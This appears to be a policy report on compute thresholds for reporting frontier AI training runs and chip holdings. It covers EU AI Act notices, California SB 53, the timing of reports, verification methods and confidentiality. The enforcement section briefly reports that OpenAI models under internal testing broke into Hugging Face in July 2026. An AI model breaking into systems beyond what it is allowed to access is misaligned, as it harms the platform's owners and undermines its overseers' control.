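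| Training the large model used for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and scoring models | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | Does not count | Not mentioned |

A Californian developer close to 10^26 operations therefore has to decide for itself whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic data. The phrase "used to train" could cover this computing, since the model could not have learned from the data if no one had generated it. A developer that wanted to stay under the threshold could argue that generating data comes before training and is not part of it.

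### Work on somebody else's model

Cumulative counting gets harder when one company modifies another's model. The Commission treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if its changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a fixed threshold for this case. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives it as 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million.

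A company that modifies another company's freely available model using 3.5 × 10^25 operations, or 29% of the 1.2 × 10^26 used to train the original, does not become a provider in the EU. In California, the modified model is probably a "frontier model" because the original run counts, but the company is probably not a "frontier developer" because that definition depends on how much compute the company itself used or intends to use. SB 1047 would have covered the company.

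The EU result changes if the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train. The threshold then falls to a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, and the company's compute is ten times that. A company can therefore face duties because the developer of the original model kept its figures secret.

A model can also pass the 10^25 threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The first company stayed below the threshold, and the second added only 31% of the original compute, less than the one-third in the Commission's criterion. Under that criterion neither has to notify anyone, though the Commission could still classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. The Commission says that few modifications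 currently reach one-third, and it expects the number to grow.

### The EU's two-week notice

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to this article from the Digital Omnibus, that month's package of amendments.

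The second half of the rule makes early warning possible. The Act's preamble and Heim's case for early notice both rest on the point that developers can know the size of a large run in advance. The Commission goes further and expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts, so that a developer can't skip the calculation and then claim ignorance. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists.

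The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example by submitting forecast test results. The Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason, since a model with good safeguards still has the risks they guard against. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

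### The first months of enforcement

The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected providers that were already training or planning such models to notify it within two weeks, but it could not fine anyone for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can also designate the model on its own initiative.

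The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the Commission publicly confirmed them. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

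Both sets of requests relate to Articles 53 and 55, which cover documentation and safety. Neither appears to cover whether a company notified the Commission on time, and no case about a late or missing notice seems to have become public by early December, so it is still unclear how strictly the Commission will read "becomes known". The requests could help the Commission indirectly, because a company that describes its safety work on a very large model also reveals that the model exists.

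Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to be more active. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Benifei objected to the EU finding out from a company blog post. Officials could not have predicted the break-in from a notice of training compute, but they could have used one to identify which models to ask about.

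### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When 'Unreleased AI Models' Come into the Law's View", 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes this as a structural gap. The OpenAI models in the July incident were in internal testing and not due for release, so it is debatable whether the Act's duties applied to them.

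By contrast, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. The guidelines partly support her, because the Commission regards a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

A notice before training would make no sense if the Act covered only models already sold, so the early notice most likely applies to models a company plans to put on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports this reading, since it calls for notice of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trains a model only for its own research might then not have to give notice at the planning stage, and perhaps not later either. For a government worried about what a developer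 can do with its chips, this gap matters more than any detail of how computing power is counted.

California separately requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. The law does not require the summaries to state how much compute a model took.

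### From intention to release

A duty to report could begin when a developer first intends to train a large model. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such models. This gives the longest warning, but intent is the hardest trigger to define. A chief executive who tells investors that next year's model will be ten times larger has expressed an intent, and so has a researcher who circulates a proposal that nobody funds. Companies would also have a reason to put fewer plans in writing if an internal memo could create a legal duty.

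Planning is a more definite trigger, because a developer that has estimated a run's size has the figure in writing. The EU's rule uses this trigger and gives developers two weeks to disclose. The 2024 US proposal also covered work planned for the next six months, but it set fixed quarterly reporting dates.

A signed contract for computing power has a clear date, and the cloud provider has a copy. None of the laws described so far requires a developer to report a training run when it signs one. A contract shows that the developer will have the chips but not how it will use them, so it suits a threshold for computing power held better than one for computing power used in training.

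SB 53 uses the start of training only to decide who the law covers. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations for it, so intention matters only once training has begun. A company that starts a run with a plan for 3 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day, whereas one that plans 9 × 10^25 is covered only if it later decides to go further. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill described earlier, has a similar test. An Illinois measure also names development as a trigger, according to 虎嗅网.

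SB 53 requires covered developers to publish a report on each new model before or at release, but not to announce training runs. The report must list the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, but it can omit training compute.

California may reconsider the timing. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how well a developer can tell, before training begins, whether the law will cover it, and must prefer definitions that let developers know earlier.

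### A run of 3 × 10^26 operations

An invented example shows how much the trigger matters. On 3 May 2027, a developer's directors decide to build a model much larger than the company's last. On 2 August, the developer signs a contract for a new cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents, which the provider will deliver in stages. The developer has no other chips. On 10 January 2028, its engineers finalize the design and estimate that the run will take 3 × 10^26 operations.

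Training begins on 1 March with 50,000 chips. The cluster grows to 100,000 on 1 April and 200,000 on 1 May. The Commission's method is to apply the earlier formula for work done to each period separately and add the results.

At 10^15 operations per second per chip and the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, the first 50,000 chips do about 1.5 × 10^24 operations a day, or 4.7 × 10^25 in March. The 100,000 chips add 9.1 × 10^25 in April. The full cluster finishes the remaining 1.6 × 10^26 on 27 May. The developer releases the model on 1 September, after testing.

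In the table, every trigger except release has the EU's two-week deadline. The capacity row uses a holding threshold of 100,000 chips with a six-month look-ahead, which is adapted from the securities rules and is not an existing law.

| Trigger | Report due | Compared with the start of training | Time left before training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention: the directors decide, 3 May 2027 | 17 May 2027 | 289 days before | 376 days |
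| Contract: the developer signs, 2 August 2027 | 16 August 2027 | 198 days before | 285 days |
| Capacity: 100,000 chips are due within six months, 1 October 2027 | 15 October 2027 | 138 days before | 225 days |
| Planning: the engineers finish the estimate, 10 January 2028 | 24 January 2028 | 37 days before | 124 days |
| Start of training, 1 March 2028 | 15 March 2028 | 14 days after | 73 days |
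| 10% of 10^26, 7 March 2028 | 21 March 2028 | 20 days after | 67 days |
| 50% of 10^26, 2 April 2028 | 16 April 2028 | 46 days after | 41 days |
| All of 10^26, 18 April 2028 | 2 May 2028 | 62 days after | 25 days |
| Release, 1 September 2028 | 1 September 2028 | 184 days after | None; training ended 97 days earlier |

Only the first four triggers would let officials ask about security against theft before training starts. The others, except the release trigger, give officials some time to ask about the model before its release.

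The 2024 US proposal would also have produced a notice on 15 October 2027, one of its quarterly filing dates.

The date of the EU notice is less certain than the table shows. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after a week, on a quarter of the final cluster, so the developer almost certainly foresaw this when it signed a contract for 200,000 chips to train one model. On a strict reading, its two weeks to give notice began in August 2027. On a lenient reading, they began when the engineers finished their estimate. If the engineers had waited until 29 February, the day before training, the notice would not have been due until 14 March, when the run would already have reached about 2 × 10^25 operations. Requiring notice at least 30 days before training would avoid both the delay and the dispute over when the two weeks began.

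Reporting at the moment of crossing works badly because the cluster keeps growing. The run takes 32 days to reach half of 10^26 and only 16 more to reach all of it. Under the two-week deadline, the report on reaching 50% arrives two days before the run reaches the full threshold. Under the five-business-day deadline in securities law, the report on crossing would arrive on 25 April instead of 2 May, but the run would already be about 40% complete.

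Larger clusters leave even less warning. With 500,000 chips from the first day, the same run would cross 10^26 in under seven days and finish in just under 20, so the report on crossing would be due almost a day after training ended. Leading developers already use more chips than that in total, so a training threshold with a reporting deadline counted from the crossing may soon give no warning.

### False alarms, changed plans and leaks

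Earlier reports are less reliable. A developer that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 operations before training has to notify the Commission, but if the run uses 30% less than estimated, it will end at 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. The same error hardly matters for the 3 × 10^26 run, because even 2.1 × 10^26 is far above both thresholds. Such false alarms therefore come from runs close to a threshold, which are the runs officials have least reason to worry about.

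Plans change for other reasons too. Anthropic and SpaceX revised their agreement several times within six months, so a report filed on the day they signed it would soon have been wrong. Chips also arrive late. If the second stage in the example came two months late, the run would cross 10^26 on 6 May, not 18 April. An official given the earlier date would lose little if the developer corrected it.

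Cancelled runs are a bigger nuisance, because officials might prepare tests for a model that never appears. Developers don't publish how many plans they drop, but many reports triggered by intention would probably come to nothing, since research groups propose far more runs than a company can afford. A regulator that receives hundreds of speculative plans may overlook a serious one. A developer has committed money by the time it signs a contract, and staff as well by the time it has a final estimate.

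The risk of leaks is a stronger argument against early reports. A rival that knew the cluster's delivery schedule and learned in January that the run would take 3 × 10^26 operations could repeat the calculation above, find that training would end in late May, and time its own release accordingly. A foreign intelligence service would learn when there would first be a finished model worth stealing.

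Reports of signed contracts would probably reveal less new information than reports of planned training runs, since suppliers' filings already show some of these deals, while the size and timing of a particular run are normally secret. A law could therefore ask developers to report their computing capacity early and in some detail, and to give their estimate of the run only a month or two before training, when officials need it.

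Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. If the Commission listed a model as soon as it received a notice, competitors would learn about an unannounced training run. The Commission could instead wait until the provider releases the model, since officials can start questioning the provider before the model is listed.

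### Reports in stages

Regulators could combine early warning with reliable figures by requiring several reports, for example at 10%, 50% and 100% of a threshold. None of the laws and drafts described above does this for compute, although the EU's requirement to keep monitoring comes close. The British securities rule offers a model, since it requires investors to report again at every whole percentage point above 3%.

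For a threshold of 10^26 operations, the 10% stage would be 10^25, which is the EU's threshold. The median forecasts cited earlier were 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so about half of the models that triggered the first report would never trigger the last. Three stages would produce about 330 to 410 reports in total by then. A government office could manage that number, but it is likely to rise. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by the beginning of 2030.

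Staged reporting would be most useful for runs that grow beyond their original plan. A developer that expected to use 9 × 10^25 operations would not have to give notice under a rule that applied a 10^26 threshold to its estimate. With stages, officials would know about the run from 10^25 and could ask at 5 × 10^25 whether the plan had changed. If the developer then passed 10^26, either by continuing the run or through reinforcement learning months later, the government would already have its name and an earlier compute figure for comparison.

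The three marks add much less when the developer has estimated the run correctly from the start. On the 500,000-chip cluster, the run would pass all three within a week, so officials would receive three reports about what was practically a single event. Developers would also have to use a common method of counting, or two of them could report the same amount of computing as 10% and 15%.

A better schedule would tie reports to changes in the developer's plan. The developer would report its chips, and those due within six months, as soon as they passed the holding threshold. It would send its estimate of the run at least 30 days before training. It would then report again only if the estimate changed by more than 30%, the Commission's margin of error, or the start date slipped by more than a month. A final report would give the actual total or state that the developer had cancelled the run.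 The stages at 10% and 50% would remain as a safeguard for developers whose estimate was below the line, who would otherwise file nothing.

In the example, officials would learn about the chips on 15 October 2027, the training run by 31 January 2028, and the final total after 27 May. If the developer instead used the 200,000 chips to serve a chatbot, officials would still receive the October report but no report of a training run.

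## How can reports be checked, and who should see them?

Every report described so far, including those under the US, EU and UK approaches, relies on figures that the company worked out itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that none of the three has set up an independent technical way to verify these figures. A regulator can still compare a report with records kept by others. A company that gathers 100,000 chips has to deal with a seller, an electricity supplier, a local permit office and often a cloud provider, all of which keep records.

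### Sales records and inspections

Sales records are a good place to start checking reports, because so few companies make AI chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each government would collect several years of records from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that companies declare. International inspectors would check samples. The comparison would show fairly reliably how many chips were sold, but less reliably who holds them, because Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, and the distributors sell to many small resellers.

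In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that the US could introduce within about a year. They think nobody could track every chip, so in one of these checks an auditor would trace a random sample through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. They rate this check's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents.

Records are more useful if somebody also counts the chips, because orders alone don't show how many chips are in a data centre. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company discussed earlier, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

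Inspectors can check a company's report by visiting the site and comparing a sample of chip serial numbers with those reported. If 10% of the chips in a building are missing from the report, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one of them. The chance is almost the same for 10,000 chips as for 100,000. Inspectors can also sample from the seller's list and look for those chips on site, which would reveal chips that have left the building.

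A determined company might show inspectors fake equipment. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

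Because visits are expensive, another proposal is for officials to request chips at random by serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Owners already remove chips to replace broken ones, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre. But officials would first need a register of serial numbers and owners, which does not exist.

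### Where a chip is and how much power it uses

Software can check a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong could not answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 17 milliseconds.

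A check that estimates distance from typical network speeds, which are slower than light, narrows down a chip's location further but is easier to fool, because an owner with an unusually fast line could make the chip seem closer than it is. Chips in a warehouse cannot respond. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly start with Blackwell, the generation after the H100. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

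Electricity use is a rougher measure, but it is hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, close to the 140 megawatts assumed earlier. It also reports that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. An official who assumes a site's chips are a year older than they are will underestimate its capacity by more than a third. Power use also doesn't show whether a site is running AI or other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes one for the other.

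That review rates 20 hardware-level methods as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The next table shows these ratings beside those of Avellar and Grunewald, which measure how hard a method is to evade. Both sets are judgements from the literature, not test results.

| Check | What it measures | Feasibility (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |
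|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and export documents | Chips that left a seller | Trade data now; chip register near-term | Low |
| Cloud billing and allocation logs | Chips and hours each customer had | Now | Medium |
| Electricity use | Power drawn by a site | Now, for rough detection | Not rated |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Not rated separately | Not rated |
| Software location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | High |
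| On-site inspection | Chips in the building | Now | High |
| Counter on the chip | Operations the chip has done | Needs research | Not rated |

The "high" rating for location checks seems generous, since Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to evade them. On-chip counters are the furthest from being ready. The H100 already counts its own operations for debugging, but its owner can get at the counters through the chip's built-in software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters and another four years for enough data centres to install them. Secure counters would help with a training threshold, but a holding threshold doesn't need them, because officials only need to know how many chips a company has.

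### Auditing what a provider gives each customer

For rented chips, the best evidence is in the cloud provider's accounts. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to verify how much computing each customer received. The audits are meant to check compliance with a possible US policy that would let foreign cloud companies buy American chips, provided they supply certain customers with no more than a set amount of compute.

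The provider would gather each customer's allocation logs and billing records, and any data it has on how busy the chips were. It would calculate the operations in each job with the earlier formula for work done, add them up by customer, and compare each total with the chip-hours billed. Twice a year, it would send the results to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. No system for accrediting these auditors exists yet.

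Customer A in the earlier example rents 120,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, A would do about 6.6 × 10^26 operations over a half-year of 182 days. If the provider had no utilisation data and assumed 50%, as the method allows, it would report 9.4 × 10^26, which is 43% too high.

Most of that error disappears if the auditor wants to know A's capacity. The provider would have billed A for about 524 million chip-hours, and dividing by the 4,368 hours in the period gives 120,000 chips. But this is an average, and a customer with 240,000 chips for the first three months and none for the rest would get nearly the same bill. An auditor looking for large holdings would therefore also need the daily logs. The November 2026 export rule, which appeared after the paper, limits restricted companies' access in TPP. An audit for that rule would need the number and type of chips but not their utilisation.

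Twice-yearly audits would be too slow for early warning. A could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and the audit report might follow nearly five months later. The audits would be more useful for checking whether A's own reports were true.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits "medium" for effectiveness, mainly because a customer could spread its work among several providers. They suggest that providers share information, as American banks may do to detect money laundering. But cloud companies compete for the same few large customers, and a shared database could show each company who its rivals' customers are and how much computing they use. It would be safer for providers to send their customer lists to the regulator, which could match the names.

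A training threshold would also require somebody to tell training from other work. Software can do this with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, most flagged jobs would be false alarms if large training runs are rare. For example, if ten of 1,000 jobs were large training runs, software that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of the runs and about 50 other jobs.

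### How close can outsiders get?

Epoch AI estimates companies' holdings without access to their private records, so its published methods are a good test of what outsiders can learn.

Estimating computing stocks from public information works best for CoreWeave, the largest cloud company that specialises in AI. CoreWeave is listed on the stock market and has published both its chip count and its power capacity. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1,470 watts per chip. For 2025 it published only the power figures. From these, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000. The estimate assumes that CoreWeave installed the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. That is more than 4% of the world's stock, enough to exceed a 1% or 2% threshold.

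Epoch AI then checked whether this was plausible. About 781,000 of those H100-equivalents were already running. At typical rental prices, they would have brought in $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Applying the ratio of chips to power at a large Texas data centre gave 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6% fewer. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody outside the company has counted the chips, and the narrow range depends on CoreWeave having published accurate power figures.

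The largest owners' chip holdings are harder to estimate because their accounts do not separate AI chips from other spending. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five biggest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' total investment. The analysts' estimates can be far off. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100's generation that year, while the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000, a third fewer. Meta did not confirm whether it met its plan, and Omdia may have counted only part of the year.

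Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on what companies say. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and uses that to estimate how much power its computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers and calculated 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

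Its other estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find, though it had adjusted the method to fit some of those values. A further analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the estimate for a site is 100 megawatts of computing equipment, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 megawatts, enough for 48,000 to 95,000 H100s. Newer chips would raise these numbers by about a quarter. A regulator could therefore use an image to challenge a report of 20,000 chips at such a site, but not to decide between 70,000 and 80,000.

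Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside at all. The images also don't show which developer is renting the chips, and those arrangements are often secret.

Epoch AI estimates that its list of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. The missing sites include many under 100 megawatts. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider satellite detection reliable above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100s, but say it might fail below that. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave less paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten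 conclude that as thresholds are lowered, any control system will fail at finding hidden sites before it fails at tracking new chips or monitoring known sites. A threshold of 100,000 chips is well above the level at which they consider satellite detection reliable, if the chips are in one place.

Sales records and company accounts can link more chips to their owners than tracing buildings can. Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the rest includes about 1.1 million in China and 3.4 million with other owners, some of them unknown. Smuggling is the least certain part. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and even the low end of that range exceeds a 1% threshold.

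If officials check only the companies that report, they could miss computing sites that nobody declared. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem before the 1990s, when they concentrated on the facilities that countries declared and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency then began to consider everything it knew about a country. To find undeclared data centres, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking at suppliers of other specialised data centre components, as well as news reports and social media posts. It adds that these methods would have difficulty finding well-guarded hidden sites, such as underwater ones, though a listed cloud company is unlikely to go that far to avoid disclosure.

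### Holdings that fall outside a report

A company can stay below a threshold without lying if the law does not count all its chips together. The split may be innocent, since companies often use subsidiaries and several cloud providers for ordinary business reasons. The table lists the main gaps, each with a counting rule and a record that officials could check. Most of the rules were suggested in earlier sections, and no existing law applies them all to compute.

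| Gap | Counting rule | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates each hold a part | Count every chip that one parent can direct | Company registers and lists of owners |
| Many sites, each below the threshold | Add up all sites, whether or not a network joins them | Chip sales and electricity connections |
| Several cloud providers | Count the customer's total across providers | Providers' customer lists, matched by the regulator |
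| A reseller conceals the user | Treat the reseller as the user until it names its customers | Provider's contracts and the reseller's records |
| Purchases timed around a reporting date | Count the highest holding in the period, plus chips due within six months | Delivery and acceptance dates |
| Capacity in other countries | Count chips worldwide | Export filings, chip makers' sales and satellite images |

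The most studied gap is that a developer can divide its computing among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid a report. It cites an analysis showing that the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train BLOOM, a freely available language model, could have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. A rule that examined each job would have missed the total. Counting the customer's chips would have worked better, if the regulator received every provider's list.

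Timing matters most if companies report only what they hold on a fixed date. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 chips and the law counts only chips held on the last day of each quarter. A company that has 95,000 chips that day and receives 20,000 more the next would not have to report for another three months. Under a six-month look-ahead, it would have reported the 20,000 chips before they arrived.

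Computing capacity abroad is the hardest to check. A government can require a domestic company to report its chips everywhere, but it may not be able to inspect those held abroad. Sales records help with American chips, because exporters to some countries now have to file monthly reports and licence applications include quantities. They are little help with Huawei chips, or with chips that have been resold several times.

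A company that deliberately hides chips will probably leave gaps in several records at once. If a provider listed 90,000 chips for a customer that reported 40,000, an official would only need to ask about the difference. The checks don't all have to be precise. A satellite estimate with a 40% error is still useful if a company has left out an entire site.

### Public, confidential or delayed

In the US, anyone can read a Schedule 13D on the SEC's website, while the Commerce Department's AI reports would have been secret. Public reports would help with verification. Epoch AI could test its estimate of CoreWeave's chips against revenue because both the power figures and the accounts were public. Suppliers, rivals and former employees could also notice a false total, without being paid to look. If only the regulator sees the figure, it must find the error itself. The most likely recipient in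 the US is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration requested $450 million for it for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald, who describe these limits, do not expect that to close the gap fully.

Another argument for publication is democratic. If a few companies control most of the world's AI computing, voters and legislators have an interest in knowing which ones and how fast their shares are growing. A confidential register would inform the officials who keep it but not the public debate. Outside estimates already show roughly which companies have the most computing, though the ranges are wide.

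Companies would object that an exact figure is a trade secret. The objection is weak for CoreWeave, whose holdings outsiders can already estimate to within about 5%. It is stronger for Google, which does not disclose how it divides its chips between research and products. Competitors would learn from a precise figure for Google DeepMind how much Google was investing in its next models. Site-by-site figures would reveal more, including when a particular cluster would be ready.

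The locations of the largest data centres are mostly public. Local governments in the US often publish permits online that include addresses, building plans and the number of generators. Google publishes a directory of its data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which adds that independent lists vary in accuracy. An attacker would find it harder to learn which developer uses a building and what is stored there. A public report should therefore leave out sites and customers. The regulator could store its customer lists separately from the company totals, so that someone who broke into one system would not get both.

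Disclosure could either intensify rivalry or ease it. A developer that learns a competitor has doubled its chips may rush to buy more. But ignorance can also drive a race. In the late 1950s American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which added to the pressure to build more American ones. If a rival assumes that OpenAI is at the top of Epoch AI's range when it is really at the bottom, an accurate figure would reassure it. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

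Publishing reports could also make it easier for companies to coordinate on prices. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, and several of them rent capacity to others. If each could see the others' exact capacity every quarter, they could tell whether anyone was adding supply and keep prices high without an agreement. Old or approximate figures would be less useful for coordinating.

Delay and bands both reduce these risks. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, and at that rate a figure published six months late would show only half of what a company has now. Bands could follow the earlier steps of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the world's stock. On Epoch AI's estimates of use, the public would have learned that OpenAI was above 10% and Google DeepMind between 5% and 10%, although the two were only one percentage point apart. Bands would also prevent outsiders from detecting a false report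 if the true figure fell in the same band.

The best compromise is probably for the regulator to receive each company's full report in confidence, then publish the company's band and the exact total for all reporting companies twice a year, after a short delay. The total would reveal little about any one company and would let researchers check their own estimates. This combination is a suggestion and is not part of any existing law on compute.

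### Penalties and small firms

A fine has to be large enough to matter to a company that spends billions on chips. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so it is severe for a company with large sales, but a laboratory with $5 billion worth of chips and no revenue would face at most €15 million, well under 1% of what it paid for them.

A fine based on the unreported chips would avoid this. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s rent for $4.8 million a day. If the fine were 5% of that for each day of delay, a company that failed to report them for 90 days would owe about $22 million. The fine would grow with the size of the holding and the length of the delay, so a company would have a reason to correct a mistake quickly.

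The law should treat lateness, honest error and deliberate falsehood differently. Securities law punishes late reports without proof of intent. This approach would also suit a chip count, because a company should know how many chips it controls. It would be harsher for figures that depend on estimates, such as the utilisation of rented chips, so a margin of error like the EU's 30% would be fairer there. For false reports, the strongest sanction may be commercial. US export law already lets the government refuse licences to companies it distrusts and fine foreign resellers that break the rules.

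Small firms would mostly be exempt from a holding threshold of 100,000 chips. Even the suggested 10,000-chip threshold for listing customers covers only those that rent at least about $300 million worth of hardware. The 2024 proposal's disputed paperwork estimate covered at most 15 large companies, so it is a poor guide to the burden on smaller ones. Avellar and Grunewald would limit their most intrusive audits to large customers in high-risk places. They suggest that the threshold for checking whether a customer's business matches its declared use be reviewed periodically or tied to annual compute production. Tying it to production would work much like a percentage threshold.

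The burden would fall mainly on small cloud companies and resellers that have to identify their customers or have their hardware checked. A company with one server of eight H100s would lose an eighth of its capacity each time officials asked it to return a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the government lend replacements from a reserve. It would be simpler to exempt companies that small, since counting eight chips would not help enforce a disclosure law aimed at 100,000.
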